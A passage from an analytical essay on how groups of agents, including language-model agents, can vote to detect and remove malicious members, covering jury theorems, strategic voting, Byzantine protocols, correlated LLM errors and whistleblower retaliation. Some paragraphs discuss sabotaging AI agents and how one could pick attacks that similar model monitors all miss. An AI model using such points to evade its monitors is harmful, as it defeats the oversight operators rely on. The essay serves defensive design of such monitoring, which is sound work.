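When the share of malicious nodes passed about 0.3, correct verdicts fell sharply. Behfarnia and Eslami attribute this to benign nodes that prefer to abstain in such company, and the simple formula agrees well. With a reward of 3, an attack rate of 40% and p_k = 0.5, voting pays only if µ is below 0.28. (Two voters with priors of 0.25 and 0.30 would therefore act differently on the same evidence, a difficulty the common prior rules out.)

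Abstention can't be the whole explanation, though, because correct verdicts fell at the same point in a comparison design whose voters trust their monitors completely and expect every malicious node to attack. Under the payoff table, these voters have no reason to abstain at a reward of 3, however large µ is. In that design, the fall probably comes from the node counts alone, since about 21 benign nodes are watching and 12 nodes are malicious at µ = 0.3.

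### Errors in the equilibrium

The simple formula for q assumes that every benign node watches. Behfarnia and Eslami's general formula is meant to cover partial monitoring too, but it compares payoffs for different sets of nodes. The expected payoff for voting (equation 46) includes only nodes that have watched the target, while the expected payoff for abstaining (equation 47) averages over nodes that have and haven't watched, with weights P_m and 1 − P_m. But a node knows whether it has watched when it decides, and one that hasn't must abstain anyway. The comparison therefore mixes the consequences of voting with those of watching, such as the cost of the monitor and the loss of an unguarded asset.

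At the default values and p_k = 0.5, the published formula gives an attack rate of 56%. Calculating the payoffs of both voting and abstaining for a node that has monitored the suspect removes P_m, so the simple formula applies at any level of monitoring and gives a rate of 17%.

A malicious target also faces many voters, each with a different p_k. Behfarnia and Eslami calculate the attack rate that makes each voter indifferent between voting and abstaining, then take the average, but few voters are indifferent at the average. At a reward of 2.5, a voter with p_k = 0.5 is indifferent when the attack rate is 50%, and one with p_k = 0.7 is indifferent when it is 22%. At the average of 36%, the first strictly prefers to abstain and the second strictly prefers to vote. Neither has a reason to randomize, so this is not an equilibrium.

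With full monitoring and the default values, the formula for s, the probability of voting, gives −0.15/δ. This is negative for every δ, so no equilibrium exists in which both sides randomise. The attacker loses 4.6 on average by attacking a watching node, while escaping identification is worth at most 4, so it does not attack, whatever the voters do. At a reward of 3 and p_k = 0.5, the voters then prefer to abstain, so the equilibrium has no attacks and no votes, instead of a 17% attack rate.

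Voting can influence the attacker only if the monitor has a lower detection rate than Behfarnia and Eslami assume by default. They derive a minimum detection rate for the mixed equilibrium, which is 0.775 if δ is 0.2. Their formula for s also implies a maximum of 0.875, which they don't mention, and their default of 0.95 exceeds it.

None of this directly affects the simulations, because the simulated attackers attack at a chosen rate whatever their incentives. With 75% monitoring, an attack is worthwhile in the game only if the chance of a correct verdict is below about one third. If the simulated attackers reacted to higher rewards by attacking less often, as the equilibrium formula predicts, fewer watchers would get an alarm, and wrong verdicts would probably start to rise at a lower reward than they do in the simulation.

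### What a voter knows and whom it faces

The model understates how much detection errors, which were Liu, Chiang and Hu's concern, affect a voter's payoff. The errors change the value of watching and the estimate p_k, but the payoff table treats every vote as correct, even when the monitor misses an attack or raises a false alarm. If the 5% error rates also applied to the votes, voters with a reward of 3 would be indifferent at an attack rate of 35%, about twice the 17% from the simple formula.

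More seriously, the mixed equilibrium has a single probability of voting, the same after an alarm as after silence. A real voter has seen its monitor's output and would use it. With the payoffs above, it should vote if the chance that its observation is right exceeds

½(1 + c_v/(Gb))

which is 0.83 at a reward of 3 and p_k = 0.5. When malicious targets attack 40% of the time, an alarm is right with probability 0.67 and silence with probability 0.87. The voter should therefore vote "benign" after silence and abstain after an alarm. At any reward between about 2.7 and 5.8, this scheme would buy acquittals and no accusations, because most targets are benign and "benign" is the safer answer. A designer who wants accusations would have to pay more for them, but the variable reward does the opposite and pays less to a node that has detected something.

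Voters also use the earlier votes inconsistently, counting them to estimate p_k but ignoring them when judging whether the target is malicious. The first calculations with votes of unknown honesty showed that ignoring them can be reasonable, but if it is, the voter shouldn't be able to use the same tally to work out how likely the verdict is to be correct.

The malicious voters are even simpler. In the conference version, *Local Voting Games for Misbehavior Detection in VANETs in Presence of Uncertainty* (Behfarnia and Eslami, 2019), they always vote for the wrong side. In the journal version, they abstain when they can no longer change the result. In neither version do they vote honestly when they cannot win in order to gain credit, or vote several times under different identities, and Behfarnia and Eslami explicitly exclude both tactics. They also leave out the choice of target, although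 a malicious node can start as many votes against honest peers as it likes without penalty, and each one takes up honest voters' time and votes.

The rewards depend on whether the verdict is correct, which nobody in the network can observe. Bilogrevic and colleagues left that judgment to an authority that investigates later, but Behfarnia and Eslami don't say who would decide. Voters could be rewarded immediately for agreeing with the group's verdict, but this would encourage them to side with the expected majority, even if that majority is malicious.

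## Turning votes into a verdict

A majority can be wrong, and how often the group reaches the wrong verdict depends partly on the counting rule. Under the usual rule, the group convicts the target if at least k of its n voters call it malicious. With nine voters, the threshold k is 5 for a simple majority and 9 for unanimity. In the local voting game, too high a threshold left most votes undecided. Suppose now that everybody votes and that the group acquits the target whenever the threshold isn't met. The threshold then only determines which mistakes the group makes.

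### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

The argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing between two verdicts, one of them correct. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, that the voters' errors are independent, and that each voter votes for the verdict it believes correct. A majority is then more accurate than any single member, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups are less accurate.

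Nine voters who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict with probability

Σ C(9, i) 0.8ⁱ 0.2^(9 − i), summed from i = 5 to 9

which is about 98%. If malicious agents who always vote wrongly replace some of them, the rest still have to supply five correct votes. The majority is then right 94% of the time with one malicious voter, 85% with two, 66% with three and 33% with four. If two malicious voters merely stayed away, the other seven would be right 97% of the time, so nearly all the damage comes from the votes they cast.

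The condition on p also has to hold separately for malicious and benign targets, and in the running example it fails for malicious ones. A malicious target that attacks 40% of the time sets off each monitor only 41% of the time. A majority of nine honest voters who report what their monitors show would convict this target 29% of the time, less often than a single voter would, and adding more voters would lower the rate further.

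A lower threshold solves this problem. A benign target sets off each monitor only 5% of the time, so three alarms out of nine are strong evidence of malice. With k = 3, the group convicts 79% of malicious targets and fewer than 1% of benign ones. But low thresholds are easy to abuse. Two malicious voters would need only one false alarm among the other seven to convict a benign target, which would happen 30% of the time.

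### Choosing which mistakes to make

Suppose again that honest voters are right 80% of the time about either kind of target, and that two of the nine voters are malicious. The last column of the table uses the prior of 0.2 and counts a loss of 1 for keeping a saboteur and 3 for expelling a benign agent.

| Votes needed to convict | Malicious targets convicted | Benign targets convicted | Average loss |
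|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 42% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 85% | 15% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 58% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.5% | 0.17 |

A group that never convicted anyone would lose 0.20 on average, so at these stakes a simple majority is worse than no vote. Six votes is the best threshold by a small margin. It would also be the best if all nine voters were honest, with a loss of 0.02.

### Voting as if one's vote decides

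These calculations assume sincere voting, in which every honest voter reports its own observation. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting need not be an equilibrium, even when all voters want the correct verdict. A vote matters only if it is pivotal, so a rational voter combines its own evidence with what the others must have seen for its vote to decide the result.

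Suppose nine honest voters have an accuracy of 0.8 and a prior of 0.2, and convict only when the belief exceeds 0.75. Under majority rule, a voter is pivotal when the other eight split four to four. If those eight voted sincerely, their observations cancel out, leaving only the voter's own. An alarm then raises the voter's belief from 0.2 to 0.5, still below the 0.75 threshold, so it should vote to acquit.

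With a threshold of six, a voter is pivotal when exactly five of the other eight vote to convict. Its belief is then 0.94 if it has had an alarm itself and 0.5 if it hasn't, so it does best to vote sincerely. Six is also the best threshold for sincere voters, because when all voters are equally accurate, sincere voting is an equilibrium only under the rule that would be best if everyone voted sincerely.

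Unanimity is usually far from that rule. Suppose three voters must all agree to convict, the target is as likely to be malicious as benign, and both mistakes are equally bad. A voter whose monitor stayed silent is pivotal only if the other two vote to convict. If they are sincere, both had alarms, and

P(malicious | two alarms, one silence) = (0.8² × 0.2) / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.8

The voter should therefore convict against its own evidence. But if everyone did so, votes to convict would carry no information. In the symmetric equilibrium, a voter without an alarm votes to convict with a probability σ that makes it indifferent:

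((0.8 + 0.2σ) / (0.2 + 0.8σ))² × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1

This gives σ = 2/7, or about 29%. The jury then convicts 8% of benign targets, against 0.8% under sincere voting. (There is also an equilibrium in which everybody always acquits, since no single vote could change the result.)

Adding jurors does not help. With nine jurors, those without an alarm vote to convict 75% of the time. The jury convicts 13% of benign targets and acquits 37% of malicious ones, while a simple majority of the same nine voters would make each mistake 2% of the time. As the jury grows without limit, the share of benign targets convicted rises to 16%. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) is known for showing that a rule meant to protect the innocent can convict more of them, and that larger juries can make this worse.

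People only partly follow this logic. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave students private signals that were right 70% of the time and had them vote in groups of three or six. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) reports that when conviction required a unanimous vote, students with an "innocent" signal voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, whereas the theory predicts 31% and 65%.

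In theory, the share of innocent defendants convicted rises from 14% with three jurors to 19% with six. At the students' actual voting rates, it falls from about 16% to about 6%, because six people who each vote to convict a little less often than predicted rarely all do so.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that real juries can talk before they vote and can end in a mistrial. Discussion lets jurors tell each other what they know, so they don't have to infer it from being pivotal. But this works only if the jurors want the same verdict, and a malicious agent would lie in the discussion too.

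### What a pivotal vote reveals when some voters are hostile

Malicious voters distort this inference as well as the tally. In the earlier example with nine voters, a threshold of six and a prior of 0.2, an honest voter that has an alarm and finds itself pivotal has a belief of 0.94 if all the others are honest. The belief falls to 0.91 if one of the others always votes wrongly, to 0.83 if two do, and to 0.62 if three do.

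The belief falls because some of the five votes to convict may come from saboteurs framing a benign target. With three saboteurs, the belief drops below 0.75, so even an honest voter with an alarm should acquit. Three saboteurs could not reach six votes on their own, but their presence makes the honest voters' evidence unusable.

Under unanimity, a single saboteur can reverse what an honest voter infers from being pivotal. In the three-voter jury, suppose an honest voter knows that one of the other two always votes wrongly. Both of them will vote to convict only if the target is benign, so being pivotal proves its innocence. If the voter instead suspects each of the others with probability 0.2, being pivotal after a silent monitor gives it a belief of 0.44 that the target is malicious, rather than 0.8. The others' votes are now weaker evidence, so the voter should vote sincerely after all.

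All this assumes that saboteurs always vote wrongly. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) points out that voters with shared goals can gain influence by forming coalitions. A coalition could split its votes to make a tally look like honest disagreement, which would be harder to account for than a fixed number of wrong votes.

### Herding and cursed voters

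When agents vote in turn, later voters can see earlier votes that they would otherwise have to infer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, describes two equilibria. In Dekel and Piccione's equilibrium, each voter acts as if the others had split equally and so ignores earlier votes. In Ali and Kartik's, voters follow their own signals until one side leads by two votes, after which everyone votes for that side.

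Suppose voters with an accuracy of 0.8 herd in this way, starting from even odds. The first two votes are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again with the next two. Nine voters then reach the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with 98% if they voted independently, and a hundred herding voters would do no better.

Herding also gives early voters a lot of influence. If a saboteur votes first and the others don't allow for that possibility, the verdict is right only 75% of the time, compared with 94% when one saboteur takes part in a simultaneous vote. Two saboteurs who vote first decide the verdict by themselves. Voters who think each earlier voter has a 0.2 probability of being a saboteur would wait for a lead of three votes before following, which helps a little. The AI agents in *POIROT* that settled on the same wrong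 culprit after reading each other's assessments may have been herding, though bad arguments could also have persuaded them.

Dekel and Piccione's equilibrium is a better reason to ignore other nodes' votes than the one Behfarnia and Eslami gave. But every vote in Behfarnia and Eslami's game has a cost, and the survey also reports Battaglini's finding that even a small cost of voting removes the equivalence between voting in turn and voting at once. Large groups then do worse when they vote in turn.

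Some voters fail to draw these inferences. Eyster and Rabin call players "cursed" if they know how often others take each action but neglect how those actions depend on private information. A parameter χ measures the neglect, from 0 for a fully rational voter to 1 for one that votes its own signal.

Cursedness can protect a benign target. In the three-voter jury, voters return to voting sincerely once χ reaches 0.5, and the jury then convicts 0.8% of benign targets instead of 8%. It also convicts fewer malicious targets, 51% instead of 63%. Rational voters partly compensate for a badly chosen threshold, but cursed voters don't, so a designer who expects cursed voters should choose a threshold that works when everyone votes naively.

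The jury experiment gives cursedness little support, since only the groups of six erred in the direction it predicts. A simpler experiment by Esponda and Vespa, which Cohen and Li (2022) analyse in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, gives it much more. A person votes with two computers on whether a ball is red or blue. The computers see the ball and always vote red if it is red, but only sometimes vote blue if it is blue. The person's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only with a blue ball, so the right choice is always blue.

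When everyone voted at once, 22% of the participants worked this out, compared with 76% when they saw the computers' votes first. Cohen and Li infer that people learn from events they observe but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. Practice transferred poorly, since the share who voted strategically dropped by about 54 percentage points when participants had to vote simultaneously after 90 rounds of voting second.

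Showing agents the earlier votes therefore helps them reason but also exposes them to herding. If voters may be malicious, a secret simultaneous vote with a well-chosen threshold seems safer, because it gives no advantage to whoever votes first and works even if honest voters are cursed.

### Agreement without a culprit

Engineers of distributed computer systems handle untrustworthy members in another way, called Byzantine fault tolerance. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on whether to attack. A Byzantine protocol assumes only that at most f members are traitors. These traitors may lie, stay silent or tell different peers different things, and the protocol needs no prior and no theory of what they want.

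In the standard setting, where messages may arrive late, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Ten members can therefore tolerate three traitors, but nine can tolerate only two. With exactly 3f + 1 members, each honest member waits for 2f + 1 members to back the same value before accepting it. Two different values can't both get that much backing, because any two sets of 2f + 1 members share at least f + 1 members. At least one of those is honest, and an honest member doesn't back two different values.

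This guarantees that all honest members adopt the same verdict, and that the verdict matches their initial opinion if they all started with the same one. If they started out divided, the verdict may be wrong. Seven honest voters with an accuracy of 0.8 all start with the correct opinion only 21% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't ensure a correct verdict in the other 79% of cases.

Agreement also does not establish who is malicious. If an agent signs two contradictory messages, the signatures prove its misconduct, but an agent that tells everyone the same lie about what it saw has followed the protocol, and its report looks like an honest monitoring error.

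The limit f is also an assumption about how many agents are malicious. If each of nine agents is malicious with probability 0.2, independently of the others, there is a 26% chance that more than two are. The risk is greater if one malicious agent can corrupt others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can exploit its peers' trust to take over a whole network.

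A Byzantine protocol ensures that all honest members of a group see the same tally whatever the traitors do, as long as there are few enough of them. It doesn't give the probability that the target is malicious. A Bayesian threshold does, but it depends on estimates of accuracy and motive. A group can use the protocol to agree on the tally and the threshold to decide what the tally justifies. Researchers have begun adapting Byzantine protocols to teams of language-model agents, where the quality of the honest votes is also a problem.

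### Nine models, about two votes

Condorcet's theorem also requires independent errors, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between voters' errors into an effective number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so

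n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Doubling the panel to 18 similar models would raise this only to 2.35, and adding more could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent voters with the panel's error rates. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

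Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed with one another, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a different kind of task, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

Other studies have also found that models share errors, which limits the benefit of combining their answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), numerical estimates from different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth only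 about 1.65 independent ones.

Polling one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for human voters, and Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those voters. Three trading signals in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) counted as 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the majority of independent signals with the same accuracy.

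It is less clear how to choose models whose errors differ. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, which suggests that better models will not solve the problem. But Li and Hai, in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), found no clear effect of belonging to the same family after adjusting for capability. The study of small models' estimates found no clear family effect either. Measuring the errors that models share is therefore a better way to choose them than relying on a mix of developers.

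Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing code. They modelled each vote as depending partly on a factor shared by all the voters. If a voter has accuracy p and the hidden scores behind the votes have correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. At an accuracy of 0.8, the formula then gives an error rate of 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter and zero in Condorcet's theorem. (A correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to one of about 0.37 between the errors themselves, which is close to Kohli's figure.)

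Correlation also changes how much damage malicious voters do. As a rough model, suppose that honest voters share a single observation 39% of the time and observe independently otherwise, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39. With nine voters, an individual accuracy of 0.8 and majority rule, the verdict is right this often:

| Malicious voters | Independent honest voters | Correlated honest voters |
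|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 91% |
| 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 85% | 83% |
| 3 | 66% | 71% |
| 4 | 33% | 51% |

Correlation helps when three or four voters are malicious. The group then reaches the right verdict only if few or none of the honest voters are mistaken, which is more likely when they share an observation. But a group with this many malicious voters is still wrong far too often, so the improvement is of little use to a designer.

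Li and Hai chose thresholds based on the loss from each of the two mistakes, treating errors as independent. This lowered average loss from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50, on their own scale. Accounting for correlation lowered it only a little further, to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the two losses, which a group can do before it has measured any correlations.

But those measurements come from fixed sets of test questions, while a malicious agent chooses its own attacks. If all the monitors run on similar models, the agent can look for an attack that one monitor misses and expect the others to miss it too. The effective number of voters on that attack may be close to one, regardless of the average correlation.

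## When witnesses fear retaliation or wait for each other

The honest voters discussed so far have had no reason to fear the target. In practice, a witness may stay silent because the target can punish it or because nobody else has come forward, and a witness with a grudge may accuse an innocent target. How much an accusation proves therefore depends on the witness's interests as well as its evidence. Economists have developed the theory for corruption, fraud and abuse among people, where unverifiable reports are often the only evidence.

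### The price of a threat

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) describes a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor. The principal, such as an anti-corruption office, can intervene against the agent but can't see its actions. The monitor sees them and sends the principal a message. In voting terms, the agent is the target and the monitor is a witness.

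The principal moves first and announces how often it will intervene after an accusation and after silence. The target then decides whether to misbehave, and threatens the witness with retaliation if an intervention follows. The target sees only whether the principal intervenes, not the witness's message.

A simplified version shows how the threat works. Suppose the principal intervenes with probability s₁ after a report and s₀ after silence, and the target retaliates with severity r after any intervention. Reporting then adds (s₁ − s₀)r to the witness's expected cost. If the witness gains g from reporting, the target can silence it with any threat above g/(s₁ − s₀). But the principal still sometimes intervenes after silence, and the target must then carry out its threat, which is costly for the target too. The amount of retaliation it expects to carry out is g·s₀/(s₁ − s₀). For g = 1:

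| Intervention after a report | Intervention after silence | Threat needed | Retaliation the target expects to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.33 | 0.67 |

If a principal intervenes whenever it receives a report and only then, a target can intimidate a witness without ever having to retaliate. The witness stays silent, the principal never intervenes, and the principal's records look exactly as they would if the target were honest.

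Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that if the principal intervenes only after an accusation, a target that can punish all the witnesses can silence all of them, however many there are.

### Why the response has to be blurred

The principal therefore has to intervene sometimes when nobody has complained. This gives the witness plausible deniability, since an intervention no longer proves that the witness complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this garbling the information, and under their best policy the principal often ignores some reports as well.

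In their numerical example, the target gains 5 from misconduct and loses 10 if the principal intervenes. Each unit of retaliation lowers the target's payoff by 20. An intervention against a guilty target is worth 4 to a witness that reported the target and 1 to a witness that didn't. With these values, their equations give a best policy of intervening after 50% of reports and 5.2% of silences. Misconduct then brings the target no net gain, whether the target lets the witness report or threatens the witness into silence.

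If the principal kept the 5.2% baseline but acted on every report, misconduct would return. Reporting would raise the chance of retaliation by more than it does when half the reports are ignored, so a slightly smaller threat would silence the witness. The target's expected loss from silent misconduct would then be 4.8, less than the 5 it gains. Raising the baseline to 5.4% would deter misconduct again. Ignoring half the reports therefore lowers the baseline by only 0.2 percentage points in this example, and the interventions that follow silence are what mostly deter misconduct.

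Those interventions fall on honest targets, and the principal will be tempted to skip them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into the reporting system. The witness privately chooses between two lotteries, one with a 50% chance of producing an accusation and the other with a 5% chance, and the system records only the result. A recorded accusation doesn't prove that the witness chose to accuse, but the principal can still work out what share of witnesses did. If 14% of the records are accusations, then (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 20%, of the witnesses chose to accuse.

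Anonymity, the more familiar protection, is weak when few agents could have seen the act. A revised version of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* gives the example of two police officers on patrol. If one misbehaves, only the other can have reported it.

### What the number of complaints reveals

A low complaint rate may mean little misconduct or frightened witnesses, and a high one may come from witnesses with grudges. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that under any single policy that responds with some randomness both to a complaint and to no complaint, every complaint rate is compatible with every level of misconduct.

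Comparing two policies can reveal more, provided the principal changes both intervention rates by the same factor. Suppose it doubles the rate after a report from 40% to 80% and the rate after silence from 10% to 20%. The witness's expected gain and loss from reporting both double, so it responds to the same conduct with the same message as before. The target's expected loss from misconduct also doubles, but its gain doesn't, so some targets stop misbehaving. Any change in the complaint rate must come from those targets.

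If complaints fall from 30% to 12% of cases, at least 18% of targets were misbehaving before and are behaving now. A rise of the same size would prove the same thing. Complaints can rise when a target stops misbehaving because it may also stop making threats, which frees a witness with a grudge to accuse it.

The bounds are wide, since up to 82% of the targets in this example could still be misbehaving. They also hold only once everyone has adjusted to the new policy. Estimating the rates takes many comparable cases, so an operator running thousands of similar teams could use the method, but it wouldn't work for a single group of ten agents.

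If the principal changes the two rates by different factors, the change in complaints can be misleading. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the principal raises the baseline by a larger factor than the response to reports. Complaints fall from 70% to 30%, but misconduct rises from zero to 30%. Some targets had behaved well to avoid intervention, and now have less reason to because the principal intervenes against them anyway.

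They advise raising the baseline until witnesses complain, then scaling up both rates together until complaints fall. They give a suggestive example of the first step from British accounting. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only after a complaint. A firm's auditor is the natural witness to false accounts, and the firm could guess who had complained. The panel then began to investigate some firms every year without a complaint, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that there are other explanations for the rise.

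### When each witness sees a different offence

In that game, all the witnesses see the same act. But a malicious agent may attack some peers and spare others, which gives them different evidence. Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, study an offender who can wrong two people, each of whom sees only whether they were wronged themselves.

Each witness has three motives. It prefers to see an offender punished, and it has a private bias for or against conviction, such as a grudge or a friendship. It also wants to avoid the retaliation or stigma that comes with accusing, which is worse if the judge acquits.

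The judge can consider the accusations separately or jointly. If two independent offences each have a probability of 0.8 and the threshold for conviction is 0.9, a judge who considers them separately acquits. A judge who considers them jointly convicts, because the probability of at least one offence is 0.96. Courts normally consider charges separately, while firms often dismiss an employee on the joint probability. A vote on whether an agent is malicious is usually joint too, since an attack on any member is enough to make the agent malicious.

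Under a joint verdict, severe punishment weakens the evidence. If one accusation were enough to convict, two would make conviction certain, and a punishment much larger than the gain from an offence would deter every offence. But if nobody offended, the judge would have no reason to believe accusations, and offending would be safe. In equilibrium, the judge therefore convicts only when both witnesses accuse, and even then only some of the time.

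Suppose each witness accuses with probability 0.3 if the offender has wronged it and 0.1 if not. The chance that both accuse is 1% if the offender has wronged neither, 3% if it has wronged one and 9% if it has wronged both. The first offence adds two percentage points to this risk, and the second adds six. In equilibrium, the offender is only just willing to commit the first offence, so it never commits the second.

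This gives the witnesses negatively correlated information. A victim can infer that the other witness has not been wronged, so it expects the other to accuse only 10% of the time. A witness that has seen nothing can't rule out that the other is a victim. If the offender wrongs one of them, chosen at random, 60% of the time, such a witness expects the other to accuse about 19% of the time.

A real victim therefore expects less support than a false accuser. Support matters because an accuser suffers more if the accused is acquitted, so each witness is more willing to accuse if it expects the other to do so. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. The difference in expected support makes victims more reluctant to accuse and witnesses with grudges less reluctant. The informativeness of an accusation, the ratio of 0.3 to 0.1 in this example, then falls towards 1.

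As accusations become less informative, offences become more common. Suppose the judge convicts at a belief of 0.75. The offender must offend often enough for two accusations to raise the judge's belief exactly to that level, and with an informativeness of I, its offence rate is

0.75/(0.75 + 0.25·I)

This is 50% when I is 3 and 75% when I is 1. Lowering the threshold to 10% would keep the offence rate below 10%, but 90% of those convicted would be innocent.

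Forand (2018), commenting on an earlier version of Pei and Strulovici's paper, was struck that adding a second witness could make incentives for good behaviour collapse. Pei and Strulovici prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each witness accuses more often when there are two than when there is one, whether or not it has been wronged. So although the collapse looks like free riding, the problem is that the accusations are poor evidence, not that there are too few of them.

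### How far informativeness falls

In Pei and Strulovici's 2021 theorem, informativeness falls to 1 as the punishment grows relative to the gain from an offence. This result doesn't hold in general in the model they use there, because the cost of accusing varies between witnesses and can be close to zero. When convictions are rare, most accusers are witnesses with very low costs, and whether they accuse still depends on whether they have been wronged.

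Applying the paper's method for separate verdicts to the joint verdict gives the size of the gap. If tastes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the value a witness puts on punishing an offence against it, informativeness at a threshold of 0.9 falls only to about 1.76. Negative correlation still lowers informativeness, since separate verdicts would give 2.7, but the accusations keep some of their value.

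The 2024 revision, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*, gives every witness the same amount to lose by accusing. This rules out witnesses with almost nothing to lose, and informativeness does fall to 1. Pei and Strulovici also extend the result to three or more witnesses. In that case, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse, and the offender wrongs at most one of them.

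The revision also makes a stronger case for separate verdicts. When the judge asks whether each offence is probable enough, two accusations make conviction exactly twice as likely as one. Each offence then adds the same risk, whatever else the offender has done, so a victim learns nothing about the other witness from being wronged. Informativeness grows without limit in the revision as the punishment becomes more severe, whereas in the 2021 model it approaches a fixed number that depends on the witnesses' tastes.

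It grows because, when convictions are rare, only witnesses with strong grudges are willing to accuse, and having been wronged lowers the required grudge by a fixed amount. If very strong grudges are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, that fixed amount makes a larger difference to the odds of accusing as the required grudge rises.

### Milder penalties and separate verdicts

A drawback of separate verdicts is that an offender may commit both offences. In the 2021 model, with the same normal tastes and 10% of convictions wrongful, the offender commits at least one offence about 80% of the time, compared with 84% under a joint verdict, but the average number of offences rises from 0.84 to 1.12. Pei and Strulovici therefore recommend separate verdicts only if false accusers are rare and the judge can tolerate a fairly high share of wrongful convictions. With the 2024 revision's assumptions,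 severe enough punishment makes offences rare under separate verdicts, so the case for them is much clearer.

A group of agents could vote separately on specific acts, such as whether the target falsified a particular file, instead of on whether the target is malicious. This is harder if each attack is too small to justify removal on its own.

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) proposes reducing the punishment as another remedy. With a milder punishment, the judge can act on one accusation without deterring every offence, so a victim no longer depends on a second accuser. A group could suspend a suspect or limit its access before considering expulsion.

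According to Pei and Strulovici, letting the witnesses talk first helps them coordinate but makes their accusations less informative, especially when both accuse or both stay silent. Concern for other victims also makes matters worse under a joint verdict, because a victim believes that the other witness has probably not been wronged and so has less reason to want a conviction on that witness's behalf.

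### Who speaks first

If agents can choose when to accuse, their timing is also evidence. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2018) studies public accusations over two periods. A guilty person may harm someone in each period, and an innocent person may meet a potential libeller, who would benefit from a false accusation. Victims and libellers lose the same by accusing and gain the same from an arrest, so their payoffs don't distinguish them.

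Victims and libellers differ only in how strongly they expect another accuser to join them. Many offenders reoffend, so a victim thinks it fairly likely that there is another victim, while a libeller has less reason to expect another libeller. Both are tempted to wait until somebody else has taken the risk, but speaking first may also encourage another accuser to come forward, and this matters more to victims.

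In a simplified version, suppose an arrest requires two accusations and is worth 1 to each accuser, and the cost of accusing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across potential accusers. Anyone will then join an existing accusation. Victims think there is a 60% chance of another accuser, libellers think there is a 20% chance, and each accuses first if that chance exceeds their cost. Then 60% of victims and 20% of libellers accuse at once, so an early accusation triples the odds that the accuser is a victim. The other 40% of victims and 80% of libellers wait to join, so a delayed accusation halves those odds.

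Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to give delayed accusations less credence. But delay is only weak evidence against an accuser, since many real victims also wait. Waiting also makes sense for an honest witness if retaliation becomes less likely over time, for instance because the witness has left the firm.

Some universities use an escrow to spare victims the risk of speaking first. The system holds an accusation until somebody else accuses the same person, then releases both. Lee and Suen point out that two accusations made through an escrow are less credible than two made in the open, because the risk of going first deters many libellers and an escrow removes it. If the authorities require strong evidence, an escrow may even make victims less willing to report.

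Victims expect to accuse alone in Pei and Strulovici's model but expect others to support them in Lee and Suen's, mainly because the offenders behave differently. Pei and Strulovici's offender limits its offences to avoid a second accusation, whereas the offender in Lee and Suen's main model offends at a fixed rate. An agent that sabotages deliberately and understands the voting rule is closer to Pei and Strulovici's offender. An agent with a persistent defect that harms everyone it works with is closer to Lee and Suen's, and its victims can reasonably expect others to support them.

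### What carries over to a vote on removal

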